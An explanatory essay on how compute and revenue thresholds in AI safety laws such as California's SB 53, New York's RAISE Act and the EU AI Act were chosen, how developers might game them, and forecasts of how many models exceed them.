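# Numeric thresholds in AI safety policy: how they are chosen and how they are gamed

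## What a bright-line number is and which ones govern AI

A bright-line number is a fixed numeric cutoff that changes what a rule requires once someone crosses it. Examples include the drinking age and the revenue above which a small business must charge sales tax. AI safety policy, meaning the laws and company policies meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, relies heavily on such numbers. Lawmakers use them to decide which developers must disclose their safety work, and companies use them to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards. For any such number, one can ask where it came from and what people do when crossing it would put them at a disadvantage.

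The leading American example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which covers AI models whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used in all of its training, measured in FLOP.

Suppose two companies that each earned $800 million last year release models that get the same scores on every test of dangerous ability. Company A trained its model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, while Company B used 0.9 × 10^26 and has never trained a model with more.

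Company A must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using the model internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company breaches its publishing or reporting duties or its own framework.

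Company B owes none of this.

A hypothetical Company C has a model just like A's but revenue of $400 million. SB 53 also sets a threshold of $500 million in annual gross revenue, and most of the law's requirements apply only to developers above both thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Company C still has to publish a shorter report, disclose incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, but it does not need a framework and is not subject to the $1 million penalty.

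### The parts of a numeric rule

Every rule of this kind stands in for a concern that the lawmaker would measure directly if that were possible. In SB 53 the concern is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

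Nobody can directly measure the risk a model poses, so the law uses training compute as a proxy. The threshold of 10^26 operations goes back to a 2023 federal executive order. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the governor and which the legislature cited in SB 53, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value. It also acknowledges the weakness that thresholds centre on what people can measure, even where the underlying risk is something else.

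The rule for which computing counts toward a threshold gets less attention than the threshold's value but can matter just as much. SB 53 adds together the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A company therefore can't train a model with 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP, add 0.2 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning and count only the first part. The law doesn't count inference, the computing a model uses when it answers questions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union's AI Act, the 2023 order and the emerging British code don't address inference either. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly criticizes rules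 that count only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. California's rule partly addresses this criticism because it includes reinforcement learning.

Crossing the value has a consequence, in this case the duties that separate A from B. In practice, the developer does the measuring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed compute rules in three jurisdictions and found that all of them depend on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. This is a concern because, according to *The California Report*, when an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide whether it applied to them, many concluded that it did not.

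Illinois has gone further than California on outside checks. Its new law requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). But these audits cover only companies already classed as frontier developers, so someone still has to check the FLOP total of any company that claims to be below the threshold.

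Lawmakers could use a proxy other than training compute. *The California Report* discusses properties of the developer (such as headcount), the cost of the model, its test results, and its impact (such as its number of users). All of these proxies have drawbacks, as does compute. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but outsiders need information from the data centre to confirm it. Test results are more closely tied to risk and outsiders can often reproduce them, but they are available only after the model exists. User numbers are available even later, too late to ask for precautions during training. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a similar trade-off between what is easy to measure and what tracks risk. It also reports that researchers are divided. Some support compute thresholds if governments execute them well, some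 reject them as poor proxies, and others would accept them only in combination with a measure more closely tied to risk.

### Rules, standards and the ordinary case for numbers

Lawyers distinguish a rule, whose content is fixed in advance, from a standard, which someone applies afterwards to the facts. "Drive no faster than 100 km/h" is a rule, while "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and a driver may find out only in court what it meant. SB 53 uses a rule when it draws a line at 10^26. It uses a standard when it exempts from its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk any statement that was made in good faith and "was reasonable under the circumstances".

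The usual argument for numeric thresholds starts with predictability. A developer that budgets for a training run knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can tell whether the law will cover the resulting model and prepare. California's legislature evidently valued this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify.

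Numeric thresholds are also easy to enforce. American labour law exempts many businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties, and an inspector can check this in the accounts. Deciding whether a business is "too small to bear the burden" would take a hearing. Similarly, comparing a model's training compute with 10^26 operations is far less work than deciding whether the model is dangerous, at least if the compute is honestly reported.

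A number also leaves less room for favouritism. An official who decides what is reasonable can go easy on a friend, but it's much harder to do that quietly when the threshold is 10^26 for everybody. Companies tend to like a fixed number too, even when they dislike where it is set. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 while objecting that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

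Risk rises gradually, but a bright-line number changes the rules all at once, so the law treats Companies A and B as different in kind even though we assumed they are equally dangerous. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado objects that models with identical capabilities may end up under different rules. She is right, but how much this matters depends on what the line is for. *The California Report* concluded that nobody should use training compute alone, and that it works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who may deserve a closer look. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about risk for later policy. If a filter misses Company B, the state loses some information, but the mistake would be much worse if the same line decided who may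 release a model at all.

The European Union's AI Act combines a numeric threshold with case-by-case judgment. A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The regulator can also weigh other criteria, such as test results and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the threshold. This approach is probably more accurate than a number alone, but it is less predictable and gives officials more discretion.

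### Notches and kinks

How hard people will work to stay below a line depends on what happens just above it. Suppose a law taxes income at 10% for people who earn up to $50,000, but anyone who earns more pays 20% on everything. A worker who earns exactly $50,000 pays $5,000 and keeps $45,000. If she earns another $100, she owes $10,020 and keeps $40,080, which is $4,920 less. She would have to earn $56,250 to take home $45,000 again. Economists call a cutoff where the total burden jumps like this a notch.

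In the other version, the 20% rate applies only to the part above $50,000. The same worker then pays $5,020 on $50,100 and keeps $45,080. She keeps $80 of the last $100 instead of $90, which may reduce her incentive to earn more, but earning more never leaves her worse off. This kind of threshold is a kink, where the burden on each further unit changes but the total does not jump.

Both can produce bunching, where more cases fall on the favourable side of a cutoff than would be expected without the cutoff. A notch gives people a stronger reason to bunch, because nobody who could freely adjust their income would choose one in a certain range (here from $50,000 to $56,250). Economists have built formal models of who stays below the cutoff and by how much.

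The 10^26 line and the $500 million revenue line are both notches. A single operation above 10^26 brings the whole package of duties, whereas a fee on each unit of compute above that line would have made a kink. The notch may be small, though. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it, and few firms would shrink an important training run to avoid a fine of that size. They might shrink one to avoid publishing their risk assessments or binding themselves to a framework, but those burdens are harder to put in dollars.

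### What people do about a line

The worker near the notch can turn down the extra shift. This is a real response, because she changes the activity itself to stay on the favourable side. She can also do the work but ask the customer to pay in January, or take cash and not declare it. These are reporting responses, which change what is measured, classified or declared while the activity stays the same. Or she can join a campaign to raise the cutoff to $60,000. This is moving the line, which means getting the number, its definition or its consequences changed instead of complying with it.

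AI developers have the same options. Company A could have stopped training at 0.99 × 10^26 operations, or put more of its computing into inference, which no one counts. Both would change what the company does, though the second might leave the model just as dangerous. The company could also have left part of the run out of the total by arguing that it was a separate experiment. California's drafters seem to have expected some of this, since the revenue test includes a company's affiliates, which stops a firm from avoiding the test by splitting into several small ones.

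New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one, and set a $100 million floor on compute cost. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Dropping distilled models narrowed the law, while dropping the cost floor, taken alone, widened it. In California, a State Assembly committee analysis records amendments to SB 53 that confined the framework duty to large developers and gave those below $500 million a lighter report. In that case, the duties attached to the threshold matter more than the number itself. A bipartisan draft in the US House would go further and suspend state thresholds altogether by overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

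Most of these responses are legal. Turning down a shift is lawful avoidance, as is delaying an invoice where the tax code allows it, and lobbying is ordinary politics. Hiding cash is misreporting, which is illegal. Many people also earn $49,000 simply because that is what their job pays.

This last group causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence. Suppose Company B declares 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. It may have run out of money or chips, trimmed the run to stay outside SB 53, which is legal, or used 1.1 × 10^26 and lied. These cases look identical from outside, so a single firm below a line is weak evidence for any of them. Drawing a conclusion requires either a good estimate of how many firms would have been there anyway or an independent measurement to compare with the declared one.

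### Which numbers govern AI now

Compute is one of several quantities in use. An evaluation trigger is a test result that, under a law or a company's policy, calls for further safeguards or review. A risk limit is the highest probability or expected amount of harm that a rule accepts. Approval votes have two thresholds, the majority needed to approve and the quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for the vote to count.

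| Type | Example in AI policy | What the number does | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53 | Brings disclosure and reporting duties, most of them only above $500 million revenue | In force |
| Test score | Capability thresholds in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Call for stronger security and deployment controls | Company policy; SB 53 makes large developers comply with their own frameworks |
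| Risk limit | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Fixes the size of harm that counts, with no numeric probability | In force, but only half a risk limit |
| Approval vote | Two-thirds vote in California's legislature for an urgency clause | Lets a new AI law take effect at once | In force; a general rule for state bills |

Governments have set other compute thresholds besides the one in the table. The European threshold of 10^25 is in force, but the 2023 executive order no longer is. New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Both states use California's threshold of 10^26.

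The companies set the thresholds in the test-score row themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how all three companies tie stronger controls to capability thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to define such thresholds but lets the developer decide what they are, and it penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. The developer may also change the thresholds by rewriting the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

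The last two rows have little detail because the rules themselves have little. SB 53 requires large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, but prescribes no number of votes for that decision. The two-thirds figure comes from *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), which also notes that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Crossing 10^26 in California brings more paperwork and more exposure to the Attorney General, but does not require a developer to stop.

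On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not enacted them. If it does, and if it keeps a compute threshold to decide which companies are covered, a company above the threshold will have a much stronger reason to get below it.

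## Legislative records on how compute thresholds were chosen

The 2023 American executive order and the European Union's AI Act, the two texts that later lawmakers drew on, contain no calculation showing that models become dangerous at a compute figure such as 10^26. Their drafters picked round powers of ten close to or somewhat above the compute used to train the largest models of the day. Much of the recorded bargaining since then has been about the dollar figures that accompany the compute thresholds.

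### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text that its developer has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. These two quantities are enough for a good estimate:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and the training program then uses about four more operations to work out how to change that parameter to reduce the error.

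Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the European threshold. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European threshold but well under half of California's. Meta published roughly these sizes in 2024 for two of its Llama models. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP with the larger one.

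A second method starts from the speed of the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so 10,000 of them would take about a year to reach 10^26. In practice they would take two or three times as long, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data.

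Both methods leave room for judgement about what to count. For example, many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the formula should include only that fraction. Heim and Koessler, who were both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance is based on pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of), and that it is impractical to re-measure a model each time someone fine-tunes it. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which weakens the argument that training after pre-training adds little.

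They also thought that the exact counting method hardly mattered while the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. They were right about most models, which are far from any threshold, but the counting method alone can determine whether the law applies to a model close to one.

The laws in force count compute that Heim and Koessler would leave out. A recital in the AI Act includes compute used for anything that enhances the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, and SB 53 also includes later training. Neither counting nor excluding this compute accurately reflects how much the later work improves a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If it used only 1% as much compute as the original run, counting it would raise the total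 by just 1%.

### The executive order's two numbers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and what they found in red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

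The order gives no reason for either figure. Both were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions.

The 10^26 figure suggests that the threshold was set relative to existing models. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, probably the strongest model at the time, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who then led the lab Cohere For AI, pointed out in 2024 that no model in use met the order's criterion. A threshold just above existing models makes sense if the government wants advance notice of the next generation. But this is a guess based on the number itself, and the same reasoning would have supported 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26.

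The reasoning behind the biological threshold is harder to reconstruct. The order's drafters were worried about engineered pathogens, and a specialised model can learn to design proteins with far less compute than a general model needs. This explains why the number is lower than the general threshold, but not why it is a thousand times lower.

The order contains no cost figure either, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated one in early 2024 in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed that a well-run project gets 40% of an Nvidia H100 chip's top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Each chip performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour at that rate, so 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour this costs $69 million, and Clark added half as much again for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million. By the same method, he put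 the cost of reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations at $10.4 million.

President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. By then, California lawmakers had already copied 10^26 into a bill.

### Europe's numbers

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold, and neither did the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023. Negotiators added the figure of 10^25 behind closed doors, in the final talks later that year. The Act's recitals justify using compute on the technical ground that it is one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do. They describe the threshold as an initial one that the Commission is expected to adjust, but they don't show how the value was derived.

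The Commission came closer to explaining the European threshold in a page of questions and answers from December 2023, where it said that GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini were above it. This tied the threshold to existing models more explicitly than the American order did. The order set its threshold above every model on the market, while the EU set its own just below the leading models to include them. Much of the tenfold gap between the two numbers may come from this difference in purpose, and little from disagreement about how dangerous a given amount of compute is.

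In July 2025 the Commission added two more numbers in guidelines on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The first, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose. It is unrelated to the 10^23 for biological data in the American order. For this number the Commission gave a technical reason, describing it as roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Act's recitals treat a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The formula is consistent with the Commission's description, since 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) is about 17 trillion tokens.

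The second number determines when the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model: the modification must use more than one third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, one third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. For the 405-billion-parameter model it is 1.3 × 10^25, so a company could use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold to modify the model and still not count as a provider under this test. The Commission calls this number and the first one indicative, which leaves it some discretion. The guidelines explain why a substantial modification should matter, but the choice of one third appears to be a judgement about what counts as substantial.

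### What the states copied and what they bargained over

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Its first version also covered any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. This test would have accounted for developers getting the same ability from less compute over time, but it would have been hard for a company to apply before training. The version the legislature passed dropped the test and covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. It also applied to a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million doing so.

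At Clark's prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost $104 million, so the cost floor excluded almost nobody who crossed the compute line in 2024. But if the price of compute halved, the same run would cost $52 million and the bill would no longer cover it. A developer would then have to use nearly 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The floor allowed the bill's supporters to promise start-ups that it would never reach them, but it would also have raised the effective compute threshold every time chips got cheaper.

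Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to using scale as a proxy for danger, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, and that focusing on the largest models could give the public false confidence. He then convened the expert group that produced the California report.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold despite the governor's objection, which the legislature addressed mainly by requiring less of the companies above the threshold. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, argues that the most advanced models at any time are generally those that take the most compute to train. This supports using a compute threshold, but it doesn't favor 10^26 over 10^25. The analysis also mistakenly gives SB 1047's threshold in operations "per second", which measures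 computing speed rather than the total amount of computing.

The analysis gives much more detail about the negotiations. It lists changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns", including raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Company C from the earlier example, with its $400 million in revenue, would have needed a full framework under the previous draft. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The list includes no estimate of how many firms fall between $100 million and $500 million, and no reason for choosing $500 million over $300 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it at that point, though the committee warned that some organisations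 might not have had time to react to the changes.

One concession also made the compute threshold, a provisional number from a revoked executive order, harder to update. The earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. In the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Opponents had good reason to want this, because a regulator who can change the definition can also extend the law to more developers without a vote.

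New York went through a similar process before the RAISE Act adopted California's terms. The act dropped a provision on distilled models that had its own $5 million cost threshold. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in response to the California and New York laws, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so they most likely borrowed the 10^26 compute threshold as well. They negotiated a law that is stricter on another point, because it requires the outside audits that California had dropped.

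| State bill | Compute line | Companion number | Where the companion came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Amendment; close to the cost of 10^26 at 2024 prices |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Same figure as SB 1047 |
| SB 53, earlier draft | 10^26 | Revenue above $100 million | Same figure, now applied to the company instead of the model |
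| SB 53, enacted 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Concession to opponents |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Alignment with California |

The compute column never changes. Legislators may have regarded 10^26 as a technical matter and left it alone. Or it may have stayed the same because few firms had yet crossed it, whereas any company can check its revenue and decide whether to lobby against a revenue threshold. A revenue threshold also exempts a firm until its revenue exceeds the threshold, whatever its models can do.

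### The defence of compute, and Hooker's critique

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case that compute thresholds are useful, even if nobody derived the numbers from danger. Besides being available before training starts, compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. In their view, it is also fairly hard to game, because a developer that trains with less compute will usually get a less capable model, which is what the regulator wanted.

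Most of this depends on compute rising with risk, and that connection has several links, each weaker than the one before. More compute reliably lowers a model's loss (the error in its predictions), a relationship called a scaling law that researchers have measured over a wide range of model sizes. Lower loss generally brings more ability, but less smoothly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which their scores jumped. How much risk the added ability brings depends on who uses the model and what safeguards it has.

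Hooker criticized this chain in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, as small recent models outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. Better data, fine-tuning and more compute at the time of use all improve a model's abilities in ways that the training compute total doesn't capture. She also denied that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so a fixed number set in advance is a guess. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

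The figures on efficiency support her. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. On that trend, there would be four doublings in three years, so an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 by October 2026. A law that keeps its threshold at 10^26 therefore exempts increasingly capable models.

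Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what a compute threshold is for. Like the California expert group, they want it used only as a first filter, with capability tests then determining what the developer must do. They also accept that a threshold needs updating, and that precautions based on compute alone should lapse if tests show they are unnecessary.

Treating compute as a filter is a good reason to choose it as the proxy, at least for a law like SB 53 that mostly requires disclosure. It does less to justify the particular numbers, since a filter could be set at any exponent. Hooker's point about obsolescence also still applies, because a filter that nobody updates will eventually miss the models that matter.

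Congress is now debating whether to raise or lower the threshold, and Heim and Koessler admit that the right direction isn't obvious. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since dangerous abilities take less compute. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since smaller companies that the law was never meant to cover reach the existing threshold and bear the burden of complying. Evidence that models of a given size are fairly harmless would also be a reason to raise it.

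### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes federal regulation of developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an AI regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration. In an essay that compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, Amodei credits the company with helping to pass all three state laws, which set the compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

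The framework's stated reason for its scope is Anthropic's current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but it includes no calculation. One possible argument is that engineered pathogens and cyberattacks don't become less harmful because a rival has trained a larger model, so the threshold should follow the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, which is falling. On the nine-month trend, training with 10^25 operations in late 2026 achieves about what 1.6 × 10^26 achieved in late 2023. Anthropic's proposal would then be slightly looser than the executive order was when President Biden signed it. The European Union already uses 10^25, so firms that sell there already have to measure their training compute against that threshold.

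The dollar figures are supposed to protect smaller companies. Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, lists only five companies currently meeting both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That is probably too few, since Amazon and Microsoft also build large models, but a longer list would still consist of very large companies. The framework adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation and requires a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. It also allows a later switch to a threshold based on capability.

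Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested a companion cutoff of around $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, and invited start-ups to comment. Within a year, Anthropic had raised its proposed revenue cutoff fivefold, as California did with its own.

David Sacks, a technology investor who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In October 2026, after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, he asked whether 10^25 is still the frontier and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. He raised the subject again on November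 30, after another public appeal by Amodei. The leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks's main argument is that applying the same rule to every company helps the larger ones, because the costs of compliance are fixed. If the evaluations, reports and security reviews cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on them, while one with $500 million spends 2%. The established laboratories also already have safety teams and can absorb the expense. Huxiu makes the same complaint, describing the proposal as an expensive admission ticket for latecomers.

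Sacks has the stronger argument about what will happen "eventually", even though the dollar conditions exempt small firms. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that a 10^25 run cost $10.4 million and predicted that the European threshold would catch more companies than regulators expected. As chips get cheaper, nearly every serious AI company will train above that threshold. The compute condition will then exclude hardly anyone, and the law will in effect apply to any AI developer with $500 million in revenue, including one whose models are years behind. The framework's scope provision also leaves unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's 10^25 model has "developed" it. If it has, ordinary software companies could meet the compute condition without training a large model.

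His factor of 100 is less persuasive. It shows that 10^25 is far below the frontier, which matters if the law is about the frontier. But Anthropic's proposal is about catastrophic harm, and a model could be dangerous at 1% of the compute of the largest one. Neither side has published evidence on how much compute a dangerous model needs in 2026, so the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 depends on which mistake seems worse. Given the dollar conditions, the immediate burden of the lower threshold looks small for medium-sized firms and close to nothing for start-ups. The long-run burden depends on whether someone revises the threshold each year.

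The power to revise a threshold therefore matters more than its exponent, and critics from the safety side have attacked the leaked bill for a related reason. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it remarkably rigid, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override the frontier provisions of the three state laws, though at least one of its numbers comes from them. To block a model, the government would have to show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement and replies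 that such figures were always a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. The bill would also give the figures more weight, since they would limit when the government can stop a release, while in California they define the risks that a company must assess and report.

Congress has not settled on a threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bipartisan House draft from June 2026 adds a revenue test even to the basic definition of a frontier developer, which California bases on compute alone. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act instead defines a frontier model by what it can do. A developer may therefore not know whether the law covers a model until it has trained and tested it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and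 Ford, 2026) reports that, as of December 4, three other serious bills would let a new regulator block dangerous models, and one of them would require approval before the release of any advanced model.

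## Model counts and forecasts for a fixed compute threshold

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Training runs grow as companies buy more chips, so more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer near the state of the art. Meanwhile, researchers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, so models below the threshold can have dangerous abilities that used to require crossing it.

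Suppose the largest model in the world takes exactly 10^26 FLOP to train and is the first that can seriously help someone engineer a pathogen. Suppose also that the largest training runs triple in size every year, and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. After 27 months, the largest run takes about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, while a developer can train a model with the original pathogen skills using about 10^25 FLOP. A lawmaker who started with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then need to raise it about tenfold to cover only the leading models, but lower it about tenfold to cover every model with those skills, so a single threshold cannot do both.

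### How many models cross the threshold

In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, projects 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast is based on investment and on how developers divide their compute among models.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made a similar forecast in 2025, using the same group's list of notable models. They looked at how models released from 2017 to 2023 were spread across amounts of training compute, built scenarios for that spread through 2028, and counted the models above each threshold. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year.

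The two forecasts are roughly consistent. If the count above 10^26 grows at a steady rate between Epoch's two figures, it reaches between 45 and 95 by the end of 2028, depending on whether Epoch's years refer to their beginning or their end. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts rely on the same data and assume that spending on training keeps growing. Both would be too high if companies put more of their compute into a few very large training runs, or into using models instead of training them. Both also leave out any model that never appears on a list of notable models.

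Both forecasts are hard to compare with actual releases by late 2026, because many developers don't publish their training compute and there seems to be no complete public count. Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. From there, reaching the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2028 would take growth of about 40% a year, and reaching the top would take nearly doubling every year. Neither rate seems far-fetched.

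Even that count includes a lot of guesswork. When a developer doesn't disclose enough, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. For image and video models, it uses evidence such as which outputs users prefer and how much compute the developer has. Estimating compute from performance works only while the two keep their usual relationship. If a developer finds a way to get the same scores with a third of the compute, the estimate may be three times too high. This is a particular problem for anyone using the estimates to check whether capable models fall below the threshold.

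Fewer models may exceed 10^26 FLOP than the size of the largest models implies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, reportedly said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. This is compatible with leading models using about 10^27, since a company can release one very large model and several smaller ones. But McCandlish gave no accounting method, so it's unclear whether the statement covers compute used for reinforcement learning, which California's rule includes. McCandlish also gave no totals for individual models, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how many are close enough to 10^26 for the accounting method to matter.

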